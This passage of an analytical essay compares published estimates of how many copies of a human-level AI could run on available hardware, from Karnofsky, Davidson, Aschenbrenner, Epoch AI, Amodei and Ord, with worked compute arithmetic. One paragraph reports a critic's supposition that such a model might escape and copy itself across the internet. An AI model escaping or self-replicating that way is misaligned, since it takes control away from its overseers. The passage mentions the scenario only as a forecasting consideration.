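On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that developers may rent their computers, and that a developer who has spent 99% of a budget on renting them for training can't afford to run many copies afterwards. Karnofsky agreed that the first transformative model might use up everything its developer had. But since someone had paid for the training run when success was uncertain, he expected at least as much money to follow once the model worked. He also expected computing to keep getting cheaper, so that somebody could soon afford twice the training compute.

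OpenAI's spending supports his argument. The company rents nearly all its hardware, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it used about half its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to run models for users. Such a company can run a new model without new money by taking the old one off the machines.

Another critic, commenting on a 2024 AI safety course project that estimated how many AGIs would exist at first, thought such counts include far too little hardware. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can.) The critic considered most of the world's compute more relevant than one developer's share, because the model might leak onto the internet or escape and copy itself. Even if it did neither, its developer could outbid every other customer for rented chips, because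 it could turn them into skilled labour. Two developers with AGI would bid against each other, but the chips would run AGIs whoever won.

The project's authors replied that long contracts would tie up some of the chips, and that a government might keep its AGI on its own secure machines. The critic agreed that the developer might have only its own hardware for a while, but thought this would matter only if somebody used that time to change what came afterwards.

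Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. If OpenAI could take over all the world's working AI compute, it could run seven to ten times as many copies as on its own machines. The gap is much wider if the count starts from the compute used for a single training run, since a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million.

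Copies also have to compete with a lab's other work for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that labs use about 60% of their compute for customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment, and experiments limit the speed of research. The magazine argues that a lab should run no copies at all if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, but this goes too far, because copies could also write code and check results. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a lab has more experiment compute it could shift to copies than the 10% share suggests. Still, a lab that wants to keep its customers and train its next model can't give all its chips to copies.

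### Later counts

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the hardware used to train it. He took its training compute as 3 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed that the run lasted 115 days, so the hardware did about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A model does roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters and so needed 10^12 FLOP per token, which meant the hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second. He equated one person's writing, speaking and thinking with ten tokens a second, a deliberately generous figure, and got 300,000 copies.

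Davidson's 300,000 copies all run at the same time, whereas Karnofsky's figure is 300 million copy-years. If Davidson's copies ran for the 115 days that training took, they would use as much compute as training did and do 95,000 copy-years of work.

Davidson assumed that each later GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training each generation would then take a hundred times as much compute, and running each copy would take ten times as much. The number of copies therefore rises tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

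Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a higher estimate in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted many millions of AGIs, "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", with a tenfold speed-up soon after. He assumed the cost per token would stay flat, since OpenAI's prices hadn't risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He also put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's pace, which by itself makes his count six times higher. The abstract for his 2024 *Situational Awareness* talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes "hundreds of millions of AGIs" automating AI research.

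The course project tried five methods. Its authors considered several years and several speeds of human thought. For a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, lasting 100 days, and a human speed of ten tokens a second, the methods work out as follows:

- **Fixed ratio.** If training compute and compute per token keep the ratio they had for GPT-3, the count is about 10,000 whatever the size of the run. GPT-4's ratio gives 70,000 to 700,000, depending on how much of the model works on each token.
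- **Flat cost per token.** ChatGPT was producing an estimated 9 million tokens a second in 2024. Nearly 10,000 times as much compute at the same cost per token gives about 9 billion copies.
- **Human brain.** At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, the hardware runs 23 million. The authors said that this looked like Karnofsky's method, though he used a tenth of that running cost.
- **Chips.** About 100 million H100-equivalents producing 2.56 tokens a second each would run 26 million copies, or 87 million if later chips move data faster.
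- **Less capable tokens.** A model that needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person cuts any of these counts by a thousand, so the brain-based figure falls to 23,000. (The formula as printed has this term upside down and would raise the count.)

The authors concluded that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. Their average over all years and the first four methods was 2.8 billion, but it fell to 61 million once they removed the ten highest and ten lowest results, so the average isn't very useful.

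Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a less detailed estimate in 2024. He predicted that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and that computing clusters would be large enough to do this by about 2027. Millions of instances at those speeds amount to tens or hundreds of millions of human-speed workers. He repeated the prediction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The AIs he describes are far more capable than Karnofsky's.

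Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) gives the most concrete count, based on hardware that already existed. It estimates that OpenAI's machines could generate about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, so they aren't substitutes for 7 million employees.

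| Estimate | Hardware | One copy | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Used for a 10^30 FLOP training run | 10^14 FLOP/s | 300 million copy-years, or 1.2 billion at once after a 100-day run |
| Davidson, 2023 | Used to train GPT-4 | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 at once, or 95,000 copy-years |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A future lab's chips for running models | 100 tokens a minute | Perhaps 100 million at once |
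| Course project, 2024 | Used for the largest run of a given year | Depends on the method | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions at once |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | An eight-hour day of human work | 7 million at once |
| Amodei, 2026 | Used to train the model, around 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions at once |

Epoch AI also tried the brain-based method on OpenAI's hardware and got only about 100,000 workers. Part of the difference comes from working hours, because a brain-sized copy that runs all day does three eight-hour shifts. On equal hours the gap is about twentyfold, which comes from how little compute GPT-5 needs to run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so an hour of human software work takes 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s over the hour. Karnofsky's 10^14, which looked like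 a mistake when he wrote it, falls inside this range, while Cotra's 10^16 is at least fifty times too high for the tasks that GPT-5 can do.

### A recent model

Llama 4 Scout, with its 40 trillion training tokens, is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, against two for running:

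- Training: 6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Running at ten tokens a second: 2 × 17 billion × 10 ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s
- Training ÷ running ≈ 1.2 × 10^13 seconds, or 380,000 copy-years

If training had taken 100 days, the same machines could run 1.4 million copies at once. The size of the model cancels out, as it does in Cotra's formula.

The real number would be lower because chips that run models spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes they reach only 5 to 30% of their peak speed, usually less than in training. Ten tokens a second may also be too few. If Scout could do GPT-5's work and needed as many tokens for it, the total would fall to between 14,000 and 140,000 copy-years.

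### More compute for each task

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if most further progress comes from inference scaling, which means using more compute on each task, such as for longer written reasoning. If each task needed a hundred times more compute, the same chips could work on only 1% as many tasks at once. The first human-level AI might cost more to run than a person's wages. It then wouldn't earn profits that its owner could use to rent chips for more copies, and researchers and governments might have time to study it before it had much effect.

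Ord's 1% assumes a fixed stock of chips. Karnofsky's method gives a steeper drop because it counts only the chips that training needed. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute per task can replace about a fivefold increase in training compute, so a hundredfold increase can replace a 25-fold one. Karnofsky's training run then shrinks to 4 × 10^28 FLOP, each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s, and the total falls from 300 million copy-years to about 130,000. If the shorter training run also produces a smaller model, each token takes less compute and the drop is smaller.

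Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, had already extended Cotra's model to include the possibility that developers with enough chips could automate all cognitive work sooner by running a weaker model at enormous expense. They would start with fewer AI workers than there are people.

The length of such a shortage is less clear. One commenter on the course project expected the first AGI to need every available trick and all of its developer's compute. Another agreed but thought the AGI would find enough savings in its own operation to eliminate most of the waste within hours or days. A third doubted this because one more Einstein-level researcher might speed up a lab by only 20%. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, a hundredfold saving would take just over four years. If the developer's hardware also grew fourfold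 a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the count would recover in just under two years.

Ord describes one way to get the savings, in which a developer lets a model reason for a long time and then trains a new model to give the resulting answers directly. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, repeatedly teaching its network to predict the moves it had found through search. If the method works for general reasoning, the developer uses the extra compute during training, and running each copy again takes little compute.

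A copy that does extra reasoning doesn't always need a lot of compute, because a small model can produce many more tokens than a large one for the same compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a technique for combining many attempts at a problem that let Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

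### What agents cost in 2026

Anthropic has had AI agents research how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. A comment on *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* reports that each agent cost about $22 an hour. At the listed price of Claude Opus 4.6, that buys at most about a million tokens. A person thinking at 13 tokens a second would need 2.7 working days to produce that many. Having an agent do an hour of human work therefore costs between $1 and $22, depending on how much its tokens are worth compared with a person's.

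Running one of these agents nonstop for a year would cost about $190,000, or $22 an hour. Cotra's and Karnofsky's estimates of running costs implied 2036 prices of about $37,000 and less than $400 a year, respectively. The comparison is loose because the $22 reflects Anthropic's token prices, not only its hardware costs, and 2036 is still ten years away.

Token use gives some idea of how much work agents already do. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly a million output tokens per employee per day. At GPT-5's rate, that would equal one to ten hours of human software work per employee per day if all the tokens went to software tasks.

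Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens the world's AI chips could produce. It counted Nvidia's latest generation, about 40% of all AI compute, and assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model. For agents, which have to keep a lot of text in context, the total was 500 million to 6 billion tokens a second. That would run 50 to 600 million agents at once if each produced ten tokens a second, or 2 to 22 million if each produced a million tokens an hour. So even counting most of the world's compute, as one critic wanted, wouldn't necessarily give hundreds of millions of copies on the hardware of late 2025. That supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of demand were growing about tenfold.

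### Faster algorithms and an earlier date

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at Cotra's forecast. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had assumed. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms had become three times as efficient each year rather than the assumed 1.3 times, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. With the measured rates, Davidson's version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

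Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because that study measured a narrow task that researchers could work on directly. Later research found that progress looks much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. One reader wrote to Astral Codex Ten that no other study existed at the time, though Cotra had cited an older one covering six fields.

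A critic of the reassessment didn't accept that one bad parameter explained the miss. The critic argued that nobody can get a reliable answer by averaging guesses about something they don't understand, and saw the evolution anchor, which included worm brains, as a sign that the method had become unrealistic. The critic also attributed much of the recent progress to inference scaling. GPT-5 used perhaps ten times GPT-4's training compute at most, while earlier generations had each used a hundred times their predecessor's, so something outside Cotra's model must have made up the difference. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that inference scaling soon costs more than hiring people and so can't replace larger training runs for long. If that is right, it also limits how many copies anyone would pay to run.

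Astral Codex Ten found that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's estimated date for transformative AI. But the number of copies varies by a factor of millions between her short and long horizons.

Faster algorithmic progress also changes the count. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for training is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 in 2020. If effective compute (physical compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, developers reach the estimate around 2040, when better algorithms have cut the physical requirement to 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they reach it around 2031 with 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, about a 700th as much. Both dates assume the growth rates hold, and spending may not keep up.

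The table gives the copy-years for each date, depending on how far running costs fall as well:

| Effect of better algorithms on running cost | Copy-years, arrival in 2040 | Copy-years, arrival in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None: each copy still needs 10^16 FLOP/s | 530 million | 760,000 |
| Half the improvement, on a logarithmic scale | 7 billion | 270 million |
| Running cost falls as much as training cost | 95 billion | 95 billion |

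Earlier arrival therefore lowers the count unless the compute needed to run the AI falls as fast as the compute needed to train it. The middle row is close to Karnofsky's 300 million for 2031. It requires human-level AI to run on about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within the range that GPT-5 needed in 2025 for an hour of human software work. Harder work may take far more tokens per hour, which would move the count back towards the top row.
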